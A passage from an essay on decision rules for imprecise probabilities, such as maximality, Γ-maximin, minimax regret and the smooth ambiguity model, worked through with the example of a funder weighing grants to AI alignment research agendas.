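De Bock proves that, among rules for sets of probability functions that satisfy the Archimedean conditions, only maximality also satisfies binarity and only E-admissibility also satisfies mixing. Someone who satisfies all of these conditions must be maximizing expected value with a single probability function. This is compatible with the agreement Troffaes describes, because a finite menu never contains every mixture of its options.

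A funder who wants to keep her range and accepts the Archimedean conditions therefore has to give up either binarity or mixing. Under E-admissibility, she would accept the mixed grant over the program alone and over the agenda alone, but not when both are available, which violates binarity. Under maximality, she rejects the mixed grant when the even split is available but not when the only alternatives are the program and the agenda, which violates mixing.

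The choice of rule makes little difference to a panel that can split its budget freely. If the panel can make only whole grants, E-admissibility has a practical advantage because it requires the panel to name a chance of success at which the grant would be the best use of the money. That is reasonable to ask of anyone recommending a grant. But the case for E-admissibility is weaker when a compromise is the only available protection against being badly wrong. The mixed grant is worth more than four times as much as the agenda if the chance of success is 0.1 percent, and more than four times as much as the program if it is 10 percent.

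### Permission without guidance

When a funder is deciding whether to make a grant, maximality permits either choice whenever the range for the chance of success includes the break-even probability. This is true of many of the proposals that a panel would want to argue about, so a funder may not find the rule helpful.

Some critics say that options are never incomparable, because a person always has to choose something. DiGiovanni answers in *Cluelessness* that being forced to choose doesn't show that the person has a reason to choose one option over the other.

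The funder can decide on other grounds. In his earlier essay, DiGiovanni suggests choosing among the options maximality permits by appealing to other moral considerations, such as a duty to address ongoing atrocities. He also suggests thinking more about how to decide in such a confusing situation. He expects almost any such reason to be better than picking an estimate arbitrarily. A foundation might, for instance, keep a promise to a research group it has encouraged to apply.

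These grounds can also conceal favoritism. A panel could always fund its friends' agendas and never fund strangers' without violating maximality, as long as every proposal's range included the break-even probability. A panel using maximality would therefore need to fix its other grounds for decision in advance, or at least publish them, so that outsiders could tell whether it was applying them consistently.

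DiGiovanni responds to the charge that maximality permits too much by suggesting that the problem may be the aim of weighing every consequence for everyone, including in the distant future. This doesn't help much with the running example, where the benefits are fixed and only the probability of success is uncertain, across a hundredfold range. If the funder finds it absurd that maximality permits so much, her range may be wider than her evidence warrants.

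Maximality still settles some decisions when the range includes the break-even probability. For example, it rules out the weaker of the two teams and any wasteful way of dividing the budget.

### The objection that only the ends matter

A contributor to the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) objected that maximality discards most of the information in a range. In the contributor's example, someone thinks there is a 45 to 65 percent chance that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. At 65 percent she should support a pause, and at 45 percent she should oppose it, so maximality permits either. The two endpoints are enough to reach this verdict, which is the same as for someone who thinks the odds are exactly even. The contributor compared maximality to motivated reasoning, because it lets someone defend any choice by finding one plausible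 scenario in its favor, without asking how likely that scenario is.

The objection is correct about the mathematics of maximality. The difference in expected value between any two options changes in a straight line as the probability rises, so an option that is better at both ends of the range is better everywhere between them. Removing every probability except 0.1 and 10 percent would therefore not change which options maximality permits. With three or more options, it can change which ones E-admissibility permits, as the case of the two advisers showed.

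But the person with a range differs from the person with even odds, who is indifferent and so would be swayed by any small advantage for either side. The person with a range is not indifferent, and her range leans toward a pause. To lift the whole range above 50 percent, she would need evidence only slightly more than 1.2 times as likely if a pause would help as if it would do harm. Bringing the whole range below 50 percent would take evidence almost 1.9 times as likely if a pause would do harm as if it would help. This lean doesn't affect maximality's verdict today, but it will affect what she concludes when she learns more.

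The main reply is that the funder's evidence supports only an incomplete ranking. In an earlier online exchange, *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, one participant said that if a weather forecast gave a low estimate of 10 percent and a high one of 40, and he had no opinion about which was more likely to apply, he would weigh them equally and use 25. The answer was that this sounded like a criticism of imprecise credences, not of maximality. If the funder can say that the middle of her range is more plausible than the ends, she should use that information, which the range alone leaves out, perhaps by narrowing the range or giving some parts of it at least a minimum weight. If she can't, she has no reason to favor the middle when she decides. DiGiovanni adds that refusing to narrow the range preserves the information that she lacks a good enough reason to settle on any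 one figure.

This reply works only if the credal set accurately describes what she believes. Few people who say "0.1 to 10 percent" mean that 0.1 percent is exactly as credible as 2 percent and that 0.09 percent is out of the question. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett report that Magnus Vinding criticized maximality because one conflicting probability function can eliminate an otherwise clear preference. If the bottom of the funder's range drops from 1.05 to 0.95 percent, for example, maximality no longer requires the grant and permits her to refuse it. Γ-maximin would make a larger change, forbidding the grant at 0.95, but maximality depends just as much on the exact bottom of the range.

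Vinding would let preferences come in degrees, for example by comparing the midpoints of the options' ranges. Mogensen, who was also a judge, took the concern seriously but pointed out that maximality is meant to answer the yes-or-no question of whether a person should prefer one option to another. Clifton doubted that degrees would help in practice, because he thinks the boundaries of people's credal sets are too fuzzy to determine even degrees of preference. His doubt is strongest for the very long-run effects the competition was about. A funder who has examined one research agenda may know the range for its chance of success well enough to say more than that both choices are permissible.

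## Rules that weigh more of the range

Maximality and E-admissibility don't rank the agenda against the established program, so a panel that wants a definite answer needs another rule. Γ-maximin ranks them, but it uses only the bottom of the range. Several other rules also give weight to higher probabilities. Most of these favor the agenda under most of their settings, because its expected value could exceed the program's by as much as 9 units but fall short of it by at most 0.9.

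### The Hurwicz rule

The Hurwicz rule scores an option by α times its upper expected value plus (1 − α) times its lower. The funder chooses α, a number from 0 to 1, to express how optimistic she wants to be. Setting α = 0 gives Γ-maximin. The program scores 1 whatever she chooses. The agenda scores 10α + 0.1(1 − α) = 0.1 + 9.9α, which is more than 1 if α is above 1/11 (about 0.09). A funder who puts 90 percent of the weight on the worst case has α = 0.1, so she values the agenda at 1.09 units and should fund it.

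The threshold of 1/11 is the share of the agenda's range of expected values that lies below 1 unit. If success were worth 20 units instead of 100, the agenda's expected value would range from 0.02 to 2. About half of that range would lie below 1, so the funder would need an α of almost 0.5.

In the running example, the score depends mostly on the top of the range. If the funder uses an α of 0.25, the agenda scores about 2.6 units, and would still score 2.5 if the bottom of the range fell from 0.1 to 0.001 percent. But if the top fell from 10 to 3 percent, the score would drop to 0.83 and she should reject the grant. While Γ-maximin made the decision depend on the most doubtful adviser, this version of the Hurwicz rule makes it depend mostly on the most hopeful one, who may be the applicant. Neither rule accounts for how many advisers gave figures in between.

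The funder also has to find a value for α. She could ask what known chance of success she would find as attractive as the unknown one. If her answer is 2 percent, her α is (2 − 0.1) / 9.9, or about 0.19. But once she has answered, she doesn't need the rule for this grant, because a known 2 percent chance is worth 2 units and the program is worth 1. The rule is useful only if the same α applies to other grants, and it may not. Someone who thinks in ratios might treat any range as equivalent to its geometric midpoint. For 0.1 to 10 percent that is 1 percent, which implies an α of 0.09. For 1 to 10 percent it is about 3.2 percent, which implies an α of 0.24.

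### Ranking options by their midpoints

With an α of 1/2, the Hurwicz rule ranks options by the midpoints of their ranges. Vinding's proposal that preferences should come in degrees, which Aldred and Tremlett report shared second place in the 2026 competition, also compares midpoints. Under it, if one option has higher expected value under every probability function, the preference for that option is complete, with degree 1. Otherwise, the degree to which option a is better than option b is (M(a) − M(b)) / (h(a) + h(b)), where M is the midpoint of an option's range, h is half the range's width, and a negative degree favors b.

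The agenda's range has a midpoint of 5.05 units and a half-width of 4.95. The program's has a midpoint of 1 and no width. The midpoints differ by 4.05, so the agenda is better to degree 4.05 / 4.95, or about 0.82. The degree would fall only from 1 to 0.99 in the earlier case, where the bottom of the range dropped from 1.05 to 0.95 percent and maximality stopped requiring the grant.

Vinding defends the midpoint partly as a way to limit error. No expected value in the agenda's range is more than 4.95 units from 5.05, and any other single estimate could be further off. He offers the formula only as a simple example of a graded rule and thinks there may be better ones. In this case, using it amounts to assuming a 5.05 percent chance of success, the same figure that a uniform prior gives, so the objections to that prior also apply.

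Clifton raised a different objection, which is that the rule violates independence. Adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse their ranking, even though the background doesn't depend on which one the person chooses. Vinding replied with an example in which this happens. Options A and B have the following expected values under the four most extreme probability functions in a credal set, and Z is the background:

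| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| A with Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B with Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

A is better than B to degree 0.5 without the background, but B is better than A to degree 0.5 with it. Vinding argues that this reversal may be principled rather than a defect. If a choice should depend on the range of total value each option might lead to, it is reasonable for the background to matter, because it changes those ranges. He also points out that a reversal can occur only where maximality gives no ranking.

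The reply is consistent, but the example supports Clifton's case. With or without the background, A is better than B by 1 unit under two of the four functions and worse by 1 unit under the other two. This comparison favors neither option, so the midpoint rule ranks one above the other only because of how each option's values combine with the background's.

The degree of preference can depend on the background even when the ranking doesn't. In the earlier example of a catastrophe that would destroy 4,000 units, the agenda's own effect ranged from 0.2 to 200 units, so it is better than the program to degree 0.99. If the funder instead counts the total value of the world, the ranges are −1,998 to −180 with the agenda and −1,999 to −199 with the program, and the agenda is better only to degree 0.006. A panel that used the degree to decide how strongly to back a proposal would therefore back the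 agenda strongly in the first case and barely in the second, on the same evidence.

Clifton wondered whether to say instead that betterness itself is vague. There would then be no sudden jump between a clear preference and none, although a person would still have to draw an arbitrary line to make a decision. According to Aldred and Tremlett, if Clifton developed a graded rule, he would look at the midpoint of the differences between two options instead of the difference between their midpoints. The background cancels out of each difference, so it can't affect the ranking. For any two options, this gives the same ranking as minimax regret.

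### Minimax regret

In decision theory, an option's regret under a given probability function is the expected value of the best available option minus the expected value of the option chosen. The funder should choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. In symbols, she chooses a to minimize max [max E_p(b) − E_p(a)], where the inner maximum is over all options b and the outer one is over every function p in her set.

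If the funder backs the agenda, her largest regret is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 units, which occurs if the chance of success is 0.1 percent. If she backs the program, her largest regret is 10 − 1 = 9 units, which occurs if the chance is 10 percent. The rule therefore requires her to back the agenda. It would still do so if the top of the range were lower, as long as it stayed above 1.9 percent, because her largest regret from backing the program would still exceed 0.9 units.

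*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the general test for two options, A and B, whose values are known only as separate ranges. Minimax regret selects A if B's upper value minus A's lower value is smaller than A's upper value minus B's lower value. If the person can divide her budget, the rule gives B a share equal to the first difference divided by the sum of the two. With the agenda as A and the program as B, the differences are 0.9 and 9, so the program gets 0.9 / 9.9, or 1/11 of the budget, and the agenda gets 10/11. This split loses 10/11 of 0.9 units if the agenda's chance of success is 0.1 percent and 1/11 of 9 units if it is 10 percent, about 0.82 units in each case. Γ-maximin would still put the whole budget into the program.

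The economist Charles Manski defends splitting as a way to balance two kinds of error. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) gives the example of a disease that will kill everyone in a community unless they receive the right treatment. Only one of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save either everyone or no one. If it gives each treatment to half the community, it is certain to save half. Splitting reduces the largest possible regret from the whole community to half of it, although Manski thinks a person could reasonably argue for either policy.

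Splitting helps the alignment funder much less because her two possible errors are so unequal. It cuts her largest regret from 0.9 to 0.82 units, so the advantage disappears if running a second grant costs her as much as 0.09 units. The calculation also assumes that 10/11 of the money buys 10/11 of the expected benefit. If the agenda needs the full budget to make any progress, she should fund it in full.

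The main weakness of minimax regret, as already mentioned, is that a proposal the funder rejects can change how she ranks the others. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls it well known that rules based on minimax regret violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that forbids such changes. Suppose a rival team applies for the same money, and its work depends on the opposite assumption about neural networks. The rival's chance of success falls linearly from 9.5 percent to 0.5 percent as the agenda's rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. Success by either team is worth 100 units.

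| Option | Value if the agenda's chance is 0.1% | Value if it is 10% | Largest regret without the rival | Largest regret with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Agenda | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Rival | 9.5 | 0.5 | not available | 9.5 |

Before the rival applies, the funder should back the agenda. After it applies, she should reject it and, if she can make only one grant, switch to the program. The program is a strange choice, because at every probability either the agenda or the rival is worth at least five times as much.

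The rival's application raises the stakes of choosing the agenda and of choosing the program by the same amount, since the funder would miss out on the rival either way. This weakens the defense that the rule is responding to higher stakes of being wrong about the agenda. The agenda is still at most 0.9 units worse than the program and up to 9 units better. If she would have funded the agenda last week, receiving a proposal she doesn't intend to fund is a poor reason to change her mind. Someone on the panel could also solicit such a proposal to block the agenda.

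This problem can arise only if the new option would be the best choice under some probability function. Otherwise, the regret of the existing options doesn't change, because regret measures the distance from the best. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* therefore uses a weaker condition, under which adding options that are never strictly the best can't alter a person's choice among the others. For example, the mixed grant with 20 percent overhead could never reverse the ranking of the agenda and the program.

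Comparing only two options at a time would stop a third from interfering, but the results can then form a circle. Aldred and Tremlett quote Clifton acknowledging this about the rule he favors. The following expected values, based on the estimates of three advisers, show how it happens:

| Option | First adviser | Second adviser | Third adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grant A | 4 | 5 | 0 |
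| Grant B | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Choosing A over B could lose up to 2 units, and choosing B over A could lose up to 3, so A is better. By the same test, B is better than the program, and the program is better than A. Clifton isn't sure that graded preferences have to avoid such circles. But a panel that must rank its proposals does, so it would need to compare the whole list at once. All three options then tie, each with a largest regret of 3.

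### The smooth ambiguity model

The Hurwicz rule and minimax regret use no information about which parts of the range are more plausible. The smooth ambiguity model, introduced by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, uses a weight for every probability function in the set. The weights, written μ, express how likely the person thinks each function is to be the right one. She calculates an option's expected value under each function, applies a transformation φ to each result, and takes the weighted average:

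V(a) = Σ μ(p) × φ(E_p(a))

If φ is a straight line, this is the same as averaging the probabilities and maximizing expected value. If φ is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, low expected values count for more and the person is ambiguity-averse. The more sharply φ curves, the more averse she is. Klibanoff and colleagues describe Γ-maximin as the case of infinite aversion.

Suppose the funder gives equal weight to success probabilities of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, so the agenda's expected value is 0.1, 1 or 10 units. A square-root transformation turns these values into about 0.32, 1 and 3.16, which average 1.49. Squaring the average converts it back into units of good, so the agenda is worth as much to her as a certain 2.23 units. The same steps for other transformations give the following results. The last column shows how much weight she would have to put on 10 percent, relative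 to 0.1 percent, before the agenda was worth more than the program.

| Transformation φ(x) | Agenda's value | Verdict with equal weights | Weight on 10% needed to favor the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (no aversion) | 3.70 units | requires the grant | more than 1/10 of the weight on 0.1% |
| √x | 2.23 units | requires the grant | more than about 1/3 of it |
| ln x | 1.00 unit | permits either | more than all of it |
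| −1/x | 0.27 units | forbids the grant | more than 10 times it |

The verdict therefore depends on how averse the funder is to ambiguity, and she can hold any of these attitudes without changing her view of the evidence. Klibanoff and colleagues regard this separation as a main advantage of the model. With Γ-maximin, an observer can't tell whether a funder who uses a wider range than another has worse evidence or is more cautious. In the smooth model, the weights represent a funder's evidence and the curve represents her caution, so two program officers who disagree about a grant could find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about how cautious to be.

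The economist Larry Epstein challenged the model in 2010 with thought experiments similar to Ellsberg's. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that they create no paradox and no difficulty for separating ambiguity from people's attitude to it. Even if the model does separate the two, anyone using it still has to specify both.

The larger problem is that the smooth model requires the funder to weight the possible probabilities, and she has a range because she couldn't justify doing so. Even the equal weights in the example aren't neutral, because they depend on which three probabilities she listed. If she uses the logarithm and adds a fourth adviser who says 5 percent, the agenda's value rises from 1 unit to about 1.5. If the fourth adviser says 0.5 percent, it falls to about 0.84. Once she has weights, she could also average the three original probabilities to get 3.7 percent and fund the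 agenda. The model therefore has the main difficulty of a precise credence and adds a preference that a defender of precise credences would consider unnecessary.

Klibanoff and colleagues explain why someone with weights might still be cautious. They imagine a manager who hears several experts' different estimates of a venture's chances and has some opinion about how credible each expert is. She might think there is a 20 percent chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but recognize that this guess is much less solid than knowing that a lottery has a 20 percent chance of paying out. The concave curve represents her extra caution about the guess. This describes many grant panels well, but it doesn't show how much extra caution is reasonable, and the verdict in the running example depends on that amount.

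To derive the weights from a person's choices, Klibanoff and colleagues consider how she would bet on which probability function is the right one. Nobody could settle such a bet for an alignment agenda, because the agenda will succeed or fail only once, and neither result would reveal whether its chance of success had been 1 percent or 10 percent. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the model instead from preferences over ordinary options. In the special case they study, however, the person believes that data could reveal the true probabilities, which is reasonable for an urn she can draw from repeatedly but not for a unique research project.

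The choice of baseline matters here too, even when the funder knows exactly how good the world would be without her grant. Suppose it would be worth 100 units, and she applies φ to the total. The program brings the total to 101. The agenda brings it to 100.1, 101 or 110, and with the transformation −1/x this is worth as much as a certain 103.5. She should now fund the agenda, which she valued at only 0.27 units when she counted only her own effect. The curve is much closer to a straight line around 100 than around 1, so her caution hardly affects how she values differences of a few units.

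She can avoid this by using a curve with the same proportional bend everywhere, so that a known amount of background value makes no difference. Klibanoff and colleagues show that constant ambiguity aversion corresponds to φ(x) = −e^(−kx)/k, where k (their α) measures the aversion. The agenda is worth about 1.30 units if k is 0.5 and 0.86 if k is 1, so she should fund it in the first case and reject it in the second. The decision changes at a k of about 0.77, and few people would know whether their own k is above or below that.

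### Letting the stakes determine the range

The decision theorist Brian Hill and the philosopher Richard Bradley have both developed accounts in which a person's confidence in her estimates affects her choices, without requiring exact weights. She has several credal sets, each inside the next, and is more confident in the wider ones because they exclude less. She can rely on the narrowest set for a minor decision, but she needs more confidence when more is at stake, so she should use a wider set.

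Suppose the funder's best advisers agree on 2 to 5 percent, nearly everyone she respects accepts 1.2 to 7 percent, and only the full range of 0.1 to 10 percent covers every estimate she can't dismiss. Suppose also that both the agenda and the program produce benefits in proportion to what she spends. If she combines confidence levels with Γ-maximin, her verdict depends on the size of the grant:

| Size of grant | Range she uses | Agenda's lowest value for each unit the program would produce | Verdict |
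|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2 to 5% | 2 | fund |
| $500,000 | 1.2 to 7% | 1.2 | fund |
| $5 million | 0.1 to 10% | 0.1 | reject |

This removes one of the worst features of Γ-maximin, that a single doubtful adviser can block any grant. The adviser who says 0.1 percent now affects the decision only when a lot of money is involved. If the funder uses maximality instead, she should make the two smaller grants and may choose either way on the largest. She has to judge only that she would give up the outlying estimates first, not how much more plausible 3 percent is than 0.3 percent. She may be able to defend that judgment even if she couldn't defend numerical weights.

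She still has to decide how much confidence to require at each level of stakes. That choice is partly a matter of taste, and it determines whether a grant of, say, $2 million passes. She also has to define what counts as one decision. If the $5 million request arrived as a hundred requests for $50,000, each would pass on its own, and she would end up spending the sum she would refuse to spend at once. The approach works only if she judges the stakes by the total she is likely to commit.

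High stakes also don't clearly favor caution about the grant itself. A $5 million mistake is a hundred times worse than a $50,000 one, whether the mistake is funding the agenda or rejecting it. Under Γ-maximin, a wider range can only lower the agenda's score and never affects the program's. Minimax regret takes both possible mistakes into account. With the full range, it compares a possible loss of 0.9 from funding the agenda with a possible loss of 9 from rejecting it, each multiplied by the size of the grant, and so requires the grant at all three levels. The refusal of the largest grant therefore comes from combining nested ranges with Γ-maximin, not from the idea that confidence should match the stakes.

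### Doing well enough across the range

Policy analysts facing very deep uncertainty often practice robust satisficing, which means aiming for an option that does well enough in most plausible circumstances, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss it in connection with Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. Analysts simulate each policy in many possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. In one study of climate policy, David Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They represented the plausible futures with 1,611 sets of assumptions and judged each policy by how far it fell short of the best one under each set.

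The funder can treat each success probability in her range as a possible future. She then needs a standard for what is good enough, and the result depends heavily on which one she picks:

| What counts as good enough | Where the program passes | Where the agenda passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 unit | whole range | 1 to 10% |
| At least 2 units | nowhere | 2 to 10% |
| Within 1 unit of the better option | 0.1 to 2% | whole range |
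| At least half as good as the better option | 0.1 to 2% | 0.5 to 10% |

If she requires 1 unit, she should choose the program, which is certain to provide it. If she requires more than 1, even 1.01, the program falls short throughout the range and she should choose the agenda. Both options meet a standard of 0.1 units or less throughout the range, so she can choose either. The program passes by definition if she uses its own performance as the standard, which would be natural because that is what she gives up by funding the agenda. In that case, her choice of standard has already settled which option to fund.

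Robust Decision Making often defines good performance as low regret. If the standard is at most 1 unit of regret, the agenda passes across the whole range, because it is never more than 0.9 units worse than the program. The program passes only where the agenda's chance of success is at most 2 percent. This standard favors the grant for the same reason that minimax regret does. If she tolerates 9 units of regret, however, both options pass across the whole range and the choice is left open, whereas minimax regret still favors the grant.

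When neither option passes everywhere, the funder has to compare how much of the range each one covers. By the last standard in the table, the agenda passes across 96 percent of the range and the program across 19 percent, if she measures in percentage points. If she measures in ratios, they tie, because the agenda passes from 0.5 to 10 percent and the program from 0.1 to 2 percent, both twentyfold ranges. Mogensen and Thorstad raise the general worry that a measure of robustness looks very much like a measure of probability, which deep uncertainty was supposed to make unavailable. They suggest that the worry may be answerable, but the funder's example shows that the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of a prior would.

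Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for a good enough option instead of choosing the most robust one by some finer measure. Part of their answer draws on approval voting, in which each voter approves as many candidates as she likes and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Probability functions take the place of voters, and an option gets one approval for each function under which it is good enough. Approval voting has known attractions, and they argue that robust satisficing may share some of them.

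The analogy is most persuasive when something outside the decision fixes the standard. A health charity that has promised to keep its clinics open needs a certain amount of money, so it makes sense to choose the plan that secures that amount in the most circumstances. A funder who wants to do as much good as possible has no such target, so she has a reason to care whether the agenda is worth 2 units or 10. A rule that counts both as passing leaves out that difference.

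## Several grants, rival agendas and pilot studies

Foundations usually make many grants, and decisions that look reasonable one at a time can be bad together. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses this fact to argue that a perfectly rational person never has imprecise credences. His example is a pair of bets on rain that guarantee a profit if someone takes both, and it can easily be restated as a problem about grants.

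Suppose two teams ask the funder for money. The explanation agenda will pay off only if neural networks have compact explanations. The testing agenda looks for ways to make networks safe without such explanations, and will pay off only if they don't exist. Each grant costs 10 units, which is the good the established program would do with the same money, and returns 25 if the team is right. The funder thinks the chance that compact explanations exist is between 10 and 80 percent. Her net gains in expectation are:

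| What she funds | If the chance is 10% | If the chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation agenda only | −7.5 | 10 |
| Testing agenda only | 12.5 | −5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

One of the teams must be right, so funding both costs 20 units and returns 25, a certain gain of 5. But each proposal has a negative expected value for some probabilities in her range. If she considers them separately, maximality permits her to reject each one and Γ-maximin requires her to, so under either rule she can miss the certain gain.

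A funder with a precise credence can't make this mistake. The explanation agenda is worth funding if the chance is above 40 percent, and the testing agenda is worth funding if it is below 60 percent. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so she always funds at least one team.

Elga thinks an acceptable rule for imprecise credences must forbid rejecting both proposals but leave the funder free to accept or reject either one if it were the only proposal she would receive. He argues that no plausible rule does this. For example, ranking options by their expected value at the midpoint of the probability range avoids the loss from rejecting both. The midpoint of 10 and 80 percent is 45 percent, which gives the explanation agenda an expected gain of 1.25 units and the testing agenda 3.75, so she funds both. But under the same rule, a ticket that pays $100 if compact explanations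 exist is worth exactly $45 to her. Elga finds it strange that evidence too vague to support an exact probability should support an exact price.

Minimax regret also leads her to fund both teams, even if she considers them separately. Elga's complaint about exact prices would apply to this rule too, but it is weaker against a funder who uses such a rule only to make decisions. She has to accept or reject each grant, and she can adopt an exact policy without thinking that her evidence supports that policy alone.

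### Judging the grants together

The simplest reply to Elga is that the funder should apply her rule to whole plans. Maximality then rules out rejecting both teams, because funding both is better by 5 units under every probability function in her set. It permits the other three plans. Γ-maximin selects funding both, since the other plans have lowest values of 0, −5 and −7.5.

Elga objects that this makes a past decision matter when it shouldn't. Suppose the funder rejected the explanation agenda last month and the testing team now applies. If she must complete an acceptable plan, she has to fund the testing agenda. Another foundation with the same evidence, which never heard from the explanation team, may reject it. The grant would have the same effects whichever foundation made it, and both care only about effects, so Elga sees no reason for rationality to require it of only one.

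Elga also considers a version in which the funder's credences change to fit her earlier choice. Rejecting the explanation agenda makes sense only if the chance of compact explanations is at most 40 percent, so her range would shrink to 10–40 percent. The testing agenda would then gain at least 5 units. But she would have learned nothing new about neural networks, and Elga compares the change to becoming confident that it will rain because you have put on a rain poncho.

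Other philosophers reject the standard that Elga applies to sequences of choices. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, thinks that Elga has not established his principle about such sequences. Elga admits that he has no further argument against anyone who thinks rejecting both bets can be rational, and that he can only ask them to imagine the case vividly.

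A foundation can avoid much of the problem by considering related proposals at the same meeting. It then makes one decision with four options, and both maximality and Γ-maximin rule out rejecting everything. The problem is harder when the proposals arrive months apart.

Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* defends Γ-maximin even in that case, by having the person reason backward from the last choice, as the bettor did with the bets on rain. Here the funder would back the testing agenda if she had already backed the explanation agenda, and reject it if she hadn't. Her first decision is therefore between a certain 5 units and nothing, so she should fund the explanation agenda. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepts this argument and withdraws his claim that the rule can lead someone to reject both bets.

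The argument holds only if the funder knows that the second proposal is coming and counts what both grants do together. Real panels may not do either. A panel that judges the testing agenda only by its own effect will reject it, because its lowest value is then −5 regardless of what the panel funded before.

Reasoning backward doesn't help maximality. Mahtani (2016) points out in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that a permissive rule allows either choice at the last step, so someone who follows it can't work out in advance what she will do. Mahtani doubts that the method works for Γ-maximin either, because she thinks people with imprecise credences typically behave unpredictably when a decision falls inside their range. If you glimpse a large jar of sweets and are asked whether it holds at least 150, you will give some answer, but you could easily have given the opposite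 one. A funder who is similarly unsure about neural networks can't predict her own later decision.

Mahtani's objection fits many grant panels, whose members and moods change from one round to the next. A foundation can become more predictable than an individual by writing down its rule and binding later panels to it. But then it avoids the loss partly by committing to a plan, which is the kind of solution Elga rejected. Mahtani thinks proposals based on plans or sequences can survive her objection, though their defenders still have to answer Elga's.

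### When spreading the money reduces ambiguity

Funding both teams removes all the ambiguity because any probability that counts against one agenda counts in favor of the other. More generally, according to Buchak, a donor who uses the Hurwicz rule and starts from a world without ambiguity can reduce ambiguity by dividing money between charities only if the charities' probabilities constrain each other.

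In her example, a donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 does either 1 or 2 units of good. Suppose that for each charity, the chance of the better result could be 25 or 75 percent. Giving everything to one charity then has an expected value between 2.5 and 3.5 units. If the two probabilities can both be low or both be high, dividing the money gives the same range. But if one must be 25 percent whenever the other is 75, dividing the money has an expected value of exactly 3 units. Anyone who puts less than half the weight on the upper end of the range will then prefer to divide the money.

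A risk-averse donor has a reason to divide her money even when she knows the probabilities, provided the charities don't always succeed or fail together. Such independence doesn't help a donor averse only to ambiguity. She benefits from dividing her money when the estimates for one charity are low in the cases where the estimates for the other are high, as they might be if each charity relies on a different scientific model. If she cares about the total effect of everyone's donations and other donors have already given heavily to one of two such charities, Buchak's reasoning supports giving all her money to the other.

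Suppose the funder backs 20 alignment agendas, each costing 1 unit and worth 100 if it succeeds. They all have the same unknown success rate, between 0.1 and 10 percent, and given that rate they succeed or fail independently.

| | Success rate 0.1% | Success rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of successes | 0.02 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one success | 2% | 88% |
| Expected value if every success counts | 2 units | 200 units |
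| Expected value if only one success is needed | 2 units | 88 units |

The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, where p is the success rate. Backing 20 agendas greatly reduces the risk that none succeeds if the rate is 10 percent, but does little if it is 0.1 percent. The established program would turn the same 20 units of money into 20 units of good. If every success counts, the portfolio is therefore worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the program, the same range as for a single agenda. Γ-maximin forbids the portfolio for the same reason it forbids a single grant, while maximality permits either the portfolio or the program.

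Giving each agenda its own unknown rate wouldn't change this, as long as all the rates could be at the bottom of the range together. A portfolio helps if the funder knows something about the rates as a group. Suppose she is convinced by the field's record that the 20 rates average at least 2 percent, although she doesn't know which agendas are the good ones. Any single agenda might still have a 0.1 percent chance, so Γ-maximin forbids each grant on its own. But if every success counts, all 20 together are worth at least 40 units, twice what the program offers. Γ-maximin then favors the portfolio over the program, and maximality forbids her to reject all 20. A foundation that reviewed the same proposals one by one could reject them all.

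The assumption that the agendas succeed or fail independently is probably too optimistic. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which techniques might fail, and tentatively conclude that many of these conditions affect several techniques at once. For example, developers may be unwilling to accept the extra cost or lower performance that a safe system requires. Dung and Mai also consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time, any one of which is enough to keep a system safe. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10 percent if the techniques always fail together.

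Shared failure doesn't change the expected number of successes, but it matters a great deal if the world needs only one. In the extreme case where all 20 agendas succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is just the success rate, and the portfolio is worth between 0.1 and 10 units. That whole range is below the program's 20 units, so every rule forbids funding all 20, though most would allow or require funding one alone. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail under different conditions from the others, even over techniques that fail less often. A funder with this kind of portfolio has the same reason to prefer an unusual agenda to another version of one she already supports.

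### A pilot study

Another way to deal with a wide range is to pay for a small study before making the full grant. Suppose a pilot comes out positive for 80 percent of agendas that would succeed and 10 percent of those that would fail. If the funder's probability of success is p before the pilot, it is 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)) after a positive result.

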